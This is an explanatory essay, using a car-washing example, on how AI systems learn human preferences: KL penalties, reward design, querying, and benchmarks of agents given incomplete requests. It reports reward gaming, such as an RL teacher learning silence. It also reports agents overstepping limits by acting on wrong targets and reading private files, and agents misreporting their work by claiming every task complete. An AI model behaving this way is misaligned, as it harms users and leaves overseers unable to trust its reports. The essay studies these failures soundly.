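The KL divergence is infinite if the policy does anything the base never does. If the base were the careful washer herself, and she never used solvent, the penalty would therefore rule out solvent entirely. In practice the base is a model of her, and Cohen and colleagues show that this difference matters.

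Suppose the washer never uses solvent, but the model gives solvent use a probability of 0.001 because it has too little evidence to rule this out. The model still imitates her very closely, with a divergence of only 0.001. A policy that always uses solvent has a divergence of 6.9 from the model but an infinite divergence from the washer.

Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any rule that fits the washer's past behaviour has a twin, such as "wash as she does until a car with a roof box arrives, then do whatever scores highest". If no car has had a roof box yet, the two rules have predicted the same actions, so the recordings can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original. The twin's program is only slightly longer, because "roof box" and "scores highest" take little code.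 Once a roof box arrives, an optimiser can follow the twin and collect nearly the maximum reward indefinitely. It incurs only one small penalty, at most roughly the extra length of the twin's program in bits.

The number of recordings doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The theorem is worrying only if nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour, which they assume, and the optimiser is capable enough to find that behaviour. The theorem also bears on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe, in which they dismissed rules like the twin as clumsy. An imitator alone would seldom act on such a rule, but an optimiser has a reason to look for one.

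No real system is an ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an older open language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a chat with a student, also played by Mixtral, and rewarded it for student replies that another model judged to be positive. They capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

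With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which was scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. Ten nats are enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who stays silent in this way. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 84.7%.

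The experiment covers only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to score well, whereas in the theorem the behaviour is simple because "score well" is itself a short instruction. The researchers also used only six trained teachers, having dropped a seventh because it earned too little reward.

As a remedy, they propose using the more pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps all the rules that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible rules give the washer a 0.9, 0.5 and 0 chance of using a pressure washer on the vintage car, and a 0.1, 0.5 and 1 chance of using a sponge. The pessimistic imitator uses the sponge with probability 0.1, never uses the pressure washer, and asks for help with probability 0.9. If the true rule is among the plausible ones, a system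 that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the washer. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### When the errors are extreme

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a different weakness that remains even when the base policy is the trusted person. This weakness depends on how often the learned reward has very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

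Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, with a probability of 1/t² of exceeding t. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average learned reward goes up by roughly 10 or more, because it scores at least t in 10/t of its jobs. With t = 1,000, the KL divergence between the policies is about 0.08. With t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015, and the new policy behaves differently in only one job in 100,000. The learned reward can therefore rise by any amount while the penalty shrinks towards zero and the owner gains nothing. If the base probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 10/t at t = 1,000 would give a divergence of about 9.9.

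Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. The proof assumes that the true utility has no upper limit and that the error is independent of it, though they say independence seems false in practice. Their result for heavy-tailed errors doesn't require independence, but it proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. An upper limit on the learned reward also prevents this failure. The car's score, 10c, can't exceed 10, so the failure can't happen there, although the solvent failure still can.

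They also examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They searched for text that would get an extreme score, but using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13 nats. Later reward models may behave differently.

A quantilizer would block the policy in the example with t = 1,000,000, because that policy makes some outcomes ten million times as likely as before. But a quantilizer would not solve the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because its guarantee is also relative to the model of the washer it starts from.

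### A written reward as evidence

The methods so far restrict how far the machine goes, whether or not there is any danger there. A more selective approach is to work out which parts of the reward to trust. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those situations:

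P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the situations she considered, and β now measures how well she writes rewards.

Suppose the engineer wrote the reward 10c while picturing empty cars, sponges and soap. A reward that also penalised damage and lost belongings would have led to the same hand washes. If the machine had no earlier reason to favour one of the three candidate rewards below, it therefore treats them as equally likely. It can then choose the method whose lowest score across the three is highest.

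| Method | 10c | 10c − 20d | 10c − 20d − 15b | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wash | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Solvent | 10 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Binning the contents | 9.5 | 9.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Waterless spray | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

This machine rejects the solvent without refusing everything new. It can use the spray during the hosepipe ban, which a quantilizer could not do. It would also avoid damaging the convertible with the hose, as long as it foresaw the damage.

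The researchers tested the method in a small simulated world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test map contains no lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava, while one that infers what she might have meant and plans cautiously goes around it. In another version, two sensors have always agreed until one reads some squares as grass and the other reads them as the target. The literal robot heads for those squares, but the cautious one goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

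These versions gave the robot a ready-made label for lava. In a harder version it had only raw readings, and according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it still avoided the lava. The exact calculation is impractical, so they use approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave on the designer's map, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. The better she is assumed to be at writing rewards, the more of these demonstrations the robot uses.

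All this requires the robot to know which situations she considered. If she had pictured cars full of belongings and a bin but forgotten to assign the belongings a value, the robot would take her omission as evidence that she didn't mind losing them. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises along with harmful ones. If the waterless spray left a wax coating, and the candidate rewards had never been used to score wax, the robot would avoid it, even though many owners pay extra for wax.

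### Avoiding ambiguous worlds

Armstrong recommends similar caution about situations where the features people associate with a concept no longer occur together. His example in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* is a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. Once they exist, freeing them against their will seems pointless, and it is unclear whether anyone should change what they want. But it seems better not to create them. His rule automatically penalizes such situations, "initially at least", though other preferences can outweigh the penalty. He mentions changes in attitudes to sexuality as a case where old associations stopped holding and people could, on reflection, be content with the result.

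Armstrong admits that the rule partly overrides the person's own preferences and favours the status quo. One reader was uneasy about this, because someone born into a different world might defend that world in the same way. Armstrong replied that he treats people's current values as special because the aim is to work out the values of actual people. Another reader argued that the rule follows from ordinary maximisation. On this argument, a machine will seek out a situation that it overrates but only misses an opportunity if it underrates one, so it should guess low when in doubt.

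That argument supports avoiding ambiguous situations, but it doesn't help a machine that is already in one. When the sculptor's wreck arrives, the garage can turn it away and lose a customer, or find out what she wants.

### Asking about what varies

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use a parable about an army's neural network to show why a system should ask questions. The network seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it had learned to judge brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask about them. It could do this by keeping every rule that fits the data and asking about cases where those rules disagree.

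A question that splits the rules evenly eliminates half of them, so ten questions can reduce a thousand rules to one. But choosing among the 2⁹²⁴ rules for using the pressure washer would take 924 questions, one for each combination of facts missing from the recordings, so the machine needs some way to tell which questions matter. Taylor and colleagues also point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they may fail to detect when a question is needed.

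Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the demonstrations to choose the questions. Their example is a person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been concentrating on the cup. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't pay attention to that feature. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task.

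The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the original ones for the rest.

In simulation, a demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more on request. When the demonstrator ignored one feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than random questions did. When the demonstrator ignored two, ASQ still did better, but how much better depended on which two.

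Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before the extra demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, acted out what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person tried all three. The table gives the average change in the quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard score for workload.

| What the robot did | Change in reward | Workload | Preferred by |
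|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Acted out what it had learned | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the named feature led to an improvement, which was small. The improvement depended on the weighting, because without it the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question may therefore help mainly because the robot then knows what the person was attending to when she answered. The differences in workload weren't significant either. The robot's task was also easier than it would be in a home, since the researchers told participants all four aims in advance and the robot always named the right feature.

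For the wheel arches, ASQ looks promising if the owner cleans them on some days and skips them on others. The variation would prompt a question, and her answer could show whether she skips them because she is tired or because she doesn't care about them. If she always skips them, the lack of variation will cause the test to misclassify her habit as a firm preference. The same problem arises with empty cars, because b never varies.

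Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on what the answer could change. Suppose the machine gives a new polish a 90% chance of improving on the hand wash by 0.5 points and a 10% chance of stripping the paint. If it would otherwise leave the polish alone, asking is worth 0.45 points on average, which may be less than the owner's annoyance at coming to the door. If the waterless spray has the same odds during the hosepipe ban, when the alternative is a dry sponge, asking is worth 6.75 points. On the convertible, asking would be worth 9.5 points, since the owner would tell the machine to use a bucket and sponge. But every washer in the recordings used the hose, so a machine that asks only where the recordings vary would not ask.

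## How much preference knowledge pretrained models already hold

The washers in the recordings never worked on a car with its roof down, but plenty of people have written about what water does to car seats. A language model that has learned from such writing can reject the hose even though no recording shows anyone avoiding it. It learns from this writing during *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict an enormous amount of human text before anyone trains it for a particular job. The text includes angry reviews of valeters, insurance claims and advice on getting crumbs out of child seats, so it contains far more about what people want from a clean car than a thousand videos of hand washes do.

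For a Bayesian learner, this knowledge is part of the prior. Recordings of empty cars can't change the probability that an owner minds losing things, but a learner trained on enough text starts with a strong prior that nearly everyone does. Text can also supply many of the normative assumptions that people take for granted, such as that the owner who sighed at her wheel arches was probably tired.

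A model learns less from its reading about how one owner differs from the rest. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that an owner wants the papers on the back seat kept, then sees this owner throw such papers away twice. If owners who want them kept do this 10% of the time and the others 80%, the two occasions count 64 to 1 against keeping the papers. The probability that she wants them kept falls from 90% to about 12%. Two recordings can therefore overturn a general rule, if the model makes proper use of them. (These percentages are invented.)

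### Barnett's argument and the replies

Older writing on alignment often treated human values as too complicated to write down in a form a machine could use. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had weakened this claim. GPT-4's judgement of whether an outcome is good usually resembles a sensible person's. Developers can easily get such judgements and use them as feedback in training, instead of relying on a crude proxy like 10c. If asked about the four ways of cleaning the car, a language model would almost certainly rate the hand wash above the solvent and the bin, even if nobody had mentioned paint or belongings.

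Both sides already accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand human values. Barnett argued that if only such a machine could describe those values well, the description would come too late to help anyone build the machine safely. GPT-4 provided a decent description while it was still safe to use. One reader compared this to receiving, in the year 2000, a hundred-line program that specified human values perfectly. The real description is messier, because it is buried in GPT-4's weights and is about as good as a fairly thoughtful person's. Barnett agreed with much of this summary, but he cared more about having a description that developers can use than about whether it shows that human values are simple.

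The most common reply is that knowing a preference differs from acting on it. Someone with the perfect program would still have to make a machine pursue what the program recommends, rather than something else that matched it throughout training, as "go right" matched "get the coin". Barnett accepted this and didn't claim to have solved alignment. One reader estimated that he had dealt with part of one item on Yudkowsky's list of 43 ways advanced AI could be lethal. Pretraining data also describes careless valeters and car thieves, so a pretrained model can continue a story about either, and later training has to determine whose conduct it follows.

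Another reply disputes the history. Yudkowsky traced human values to evolution, and so to a genome that one reader estimates is about a thousandth the size of GPT-4. On that view, it is unsurprising that GPT-4 has room for human values, though it would have been surprising if a tiny model did. The complexity of human values is also a separate issue from their fragility. A description of them could be right about everything except murder, and so be nearly complete but useless as a goal for a powerful machine.

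Judging a description is also different from acting in the world. A model may answer correctly that solvent strips paint, yet fail to recognise solvent on video. A robot also has more ways than a chatbot to exploit any difference between its values and people's. Some readers weren't worried by this. One thought that people can put nearly everything important about their values into words. Another thought that a machine that follows instructions and accepts correction needs to know much less about values.

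Barnett seems to be right that a usable description of human preferences now exists for ordinary cases, and it was not obvious beforehand that one would. His argument is weaker if a machine searches for whatever scores highest under that description, because a method that nobody has written about may score higher than it should.

### Three demonstrations and a new room

General knowledge of this kind doesn't settle what a particular person wants. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can infer that from a few examples. They revised the paper in 2026 to include newer models. Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning (PBP), uses a household simulator with 50 scenes. In each case, a model gets three unlabeled demonstrations, then a new scene and an instruction such as "prepare an apple", which leaves open whether to wash the apple, whether to cut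 it and where to put it.

Of the benchmark's 290 preferences, 75 concern a single action, such as filling a glass halfway, 135 concern where things belong or how to treat a type of object, and 80 concern the order of tasks. The main experiments cover only the last two groups. In one case, the hidden preference is to put fruit on the bed. In the demonstrations, apples, oranges, a banana and a strawberry go onto beds, while a DVD goes on a table and a textbook on a shelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3 8B, a small model, put all three on the bed, while the larger GPT-4.1 moved only the fruit.

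Xu and colleagues compared three ways of planning. A model could plan directly from the demonstrations, plan after first stating the preference it had inferred, or plan after being told the true preference. The error is the number of steps that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error of the models when planning directly from the demonstrations:

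| GPT-5.5 plans from | Placement and handling | Order of tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 6.07 | 21.92 | 14.00 |
| The preference it has inferred and stated | 2.41 | 12.48 | 7.45 |
| The true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 4.96 |
| Average length of the correct plan | 15.80 | 35.87 | |

Stating the preference first reduced the overall error by 6.55 steps, and being told the true one reduced it by 9.04. The share of the gap closed is therefore

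(14.00 − 7.45) / (14.00 − 4.96) ≈ 72%

The 72% figure does not mean that the model recovered 72% of the person's preferences, because a measure of recovered preferences should not rise when the model identifies fewer of them. GPT-5.5 named the right preference in 92% of the placement cases and closed 62% of the gap there. For the order of tasks, it named the right preference in only 78% of cases but closed 78% of the gap.

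The starting point also depends on the prompt. When the models planned directly from the demonstrations, the prompt didn't mention preferences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 16.62. Telling it to work out the preference silently reduced the error to 10.14, and having it write the preference out reduced it to 8.19. So about three quarters of Gemini's improvement came from being told that there was a preference to look for. A better first prompt would have changed the share of the gap closed without giving the model any more information about the person.

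Counting steps also ignores how much each one matters. Putting the child's drawing in the bin instead of the glovebox counts as one wrong step, the same as an unnecessary trip to the tap. The models had other help when they inferred preferences, because they chose from a list that included the right answer, and GPT-5.5 read exact text logs instead of watching video. The demonstrations came from a program that followed the preference every time, so PBP doesn't test whether a model can tell a preference from a lapse, such as a step skipped out of tiredness.

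### What the demonstrations add

Removing the demonstrations gives a rough idea of how much the models already knew. The table shows how often they named the right preference. In the first column, the demonstrations and the test used the same room and objects. In the other two, the test scene was new.

| Model and type of preference | Same room | New room | New room, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
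| GPT-5.5, placement | 95.0% | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, order | 86.9% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 65.9% | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 68.2% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 could name most placement preferences without having seen the person do anything. Xu and colleagues attribute this to common sense, such as knowing that eggs go in the fridge. Common sense can't fully explain the result if many of the preferences are as odd as keeping fruit on the bed. The list of options, the instruction or the objects in the scene may have revealed some of the answers, so 82% probably overestimates how well a model can predict a stranger's placement preferences.

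The results for the order of tasks are more convincing. Few people have written down whether a particular person cleans before or after cooking. The three demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from about 19% to 78%. More demonstrations generally helped, but with diminishing returns, and one older video model sometimes did worse with five than with fewer. For the car, this suggests that a pretrained model would keep the parking permit without help, but would have to watch this owner to learn that she likes the inside done first.

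The paper also claims that preferences put into words carry over to new rooms, while imitated behavior does not. Its evidence for this is thin. Both columns of the comparison measure how well models *name* a preference, so neither shows how an imitator would have done. When the room changed, GPT-5.5 lost less accuracy than Gemini on the order of tasks, but it had read text logs, so it was not tested on changes in the room's appearance. EILEV, an older video model, lost only 4.8 points on the same measure, compared with GPT-5.5's 8.9, though it started with much lower accuracy. The results do show that a strong model with a clean record of what someone did can usually name the relevant rule in a new room.

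### Requests with something left out

In PBP, every case had a hidden preference and the models had evidence of it. In ordinary use, a model has to detect that a request is missing information, then decide whether to look for it, ask the user or guess. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this with language model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or operating apps.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter sorted their 205 phone scenarios into four groups: 70 about inferring an unstated goal, 56 about irreversible harm, 46 about privacy and security, and 33 about accessibility. For example, a user who asks to delete old documents because the phone is full still wants to keep active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed fewer than half of the scenarios but met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were near misses. Newer models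 weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Extra thinking time raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 points each and didn't help the other models.

These models have read that people should check for a backup before deleting anything. Extra thinking helped only a little, which fits the researchers' finding that agents often failed because they never checked the relevant settings. An agent can't find out whether a particular file has a backup just by thinking harder. The agents in these tests couldn't ask the user, so the results don't show how often they would have asked if they could.

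*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did allow the agents to ask questions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident or on how a real tool behaves, and comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the action affects a contained system or one that others depend on. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

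Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, but that counts only runs in which the agent acted. The precision of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest wordings, because the agents picked something plausible and went ahead.

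The agents asked a question in from 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-V4) to 44.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's coding tool). These rates include runs with clear wordings, which required no question. The software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex tool but in 10.5% in another tool, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but greater danger made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as "which box?", while a dangerous action may leave nothing unclear to ask about.

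Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) and ran each combination three times, for 20,160 runs in all. The table gives the averages for the complete version and the three with something missing.

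| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was left out, and they asked about it in almost a third of these runs. When the constraints were left out, they finished as often as before, but they broke the unstated rules nearly every time and hardly ever asked about them. An owner would notice at once if a helper hadn't washed her car, but she might never find out that the helper had read her letters.

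The zero is harsher than it looks, because agents are scored on rules that nobody has told them. Most people would guess that letters are private, but a newcomer to an office can't always guess which files are off limits. The complete version of the access-log task identifies two files as private or secret, while an ambiguous version describes them as if they were useful for checking the report, so even a careful person might open them. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of the harm from omitting a constraint than of how much the models know about people's preferences.

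The agents got no answers to their questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues gave each run that included a question the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The estimated share of runs that finished within the rules rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Answers would have helped about 65% of the agents that asked questions when constraints were missing, but very few agents asked.

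More capable models weren't reliably better here. Averaged over the four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol finished within the rules in 83.8% of runs on the complete version, slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 82.0%. On the six incomplete versions, the rates were 17.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.8% for DeepSeek. None of the three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

### From knowing to doing

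When the prompt stated a placement preference, GPT-5.5's plans in PBP were nearly perfect, with an average error of 0.14 steps, so almost all the difficulty in that setting was in finding the preference. But the plans were for a simulated kitchen, and the prompt told the model to respect the stated preference. In other settings, models fail to use what they know. For example, some models noticed Wu and colleagues' impossible premises and complied anyway.

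Agents also report their own work inaccurately. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 87 tasks, most of which involved producing files for a separate checker to test. The share of tasks the agents claimed to have finished exceeded the share they passed by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have completed every task but passed 71.3%, 69.0% and 62.1% respectively. Because these three models always claimed success, their claims gave no information about which tasks they had passed.

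The agents also missed some requirements that had been written down. The researchers extracted 509 requirements from the instructions and files that the agents could see, and the agents met between 79.6% and 86.4% of them.

These figures can't show what went on inside the models. An agent that wrongly reports success may have forgotten a requirement, lacked the skill to meet it, or believed it had met it. The owner's wheel arches are left dirty in each case, but the remedies differ. A recording or a question would help if the agent didn't know she wanted them clean. If it knew and stopped early, more information about her preferences would make no difference, and she would do better to have someone else inspect the car.

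### How human the motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce something like a machine that knows what its owner wants and normally acts on it, but for reasons no person would have. They argue that training will produce strange motives, only loosely related to what it rewarded, and that a superintelligent machine acting on them would leave nothing that people value.

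The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that a machine's motives can be safe without being fully human-like, as long as they generalise well enough for it to behave acceptably in the new situations that matter, especially those in which it could do serious harm. This is a lower standard than sharing human values.

For example, the car-washing machine might care only about producing results that people praise in reviews of valeters. This motive is odd and includes no concern for the owner, but reviewers complain about scratches and lost earrings, so the machine would still avoid the solvent and keep the drawing. It would differ from a considerate person mainly in unusual cases, such as damage that no reviewer would notice. Similarly, the earlier learner put the wrong weight on belongings but still chose the hand wash, and the owner got her 9 points. A machine with odd motives could also be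 safe if it reliably stopped when told to and asked before doing anything irreversible.

Unusual cases stop being unusual if the machine searches for them. A machine maximising good reviews could write them itself, or hide scratches instead of avoiding them. So whether strange motives generalise well enough depends partly on how hard the machine searches and what it can do. Carlsmith's argument works better for machines that carry out limited instructions than for one free to pursue its goal by any means available.

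Predicting how motives will generalise is also hard. An engineer can test the machine on a hundred convertibles, but can't safely test what it would do if it could escape all correction, because a failure there might be permanent. People predict one another's behaviour in new situations partly by assuming that others are like themselves. This assumption is unreliable for a machine with alien motives, but it isn't very reliable for people either, and some people with human motives have behaved terribly once nobody could stop them.

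One advantage of Carlsmith's standard is that parts of it can be measured. A machine that generalised well enough would become more cautious when its mistakes could do more harm, whatever its reasons. But the agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a system that other people relied on (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).
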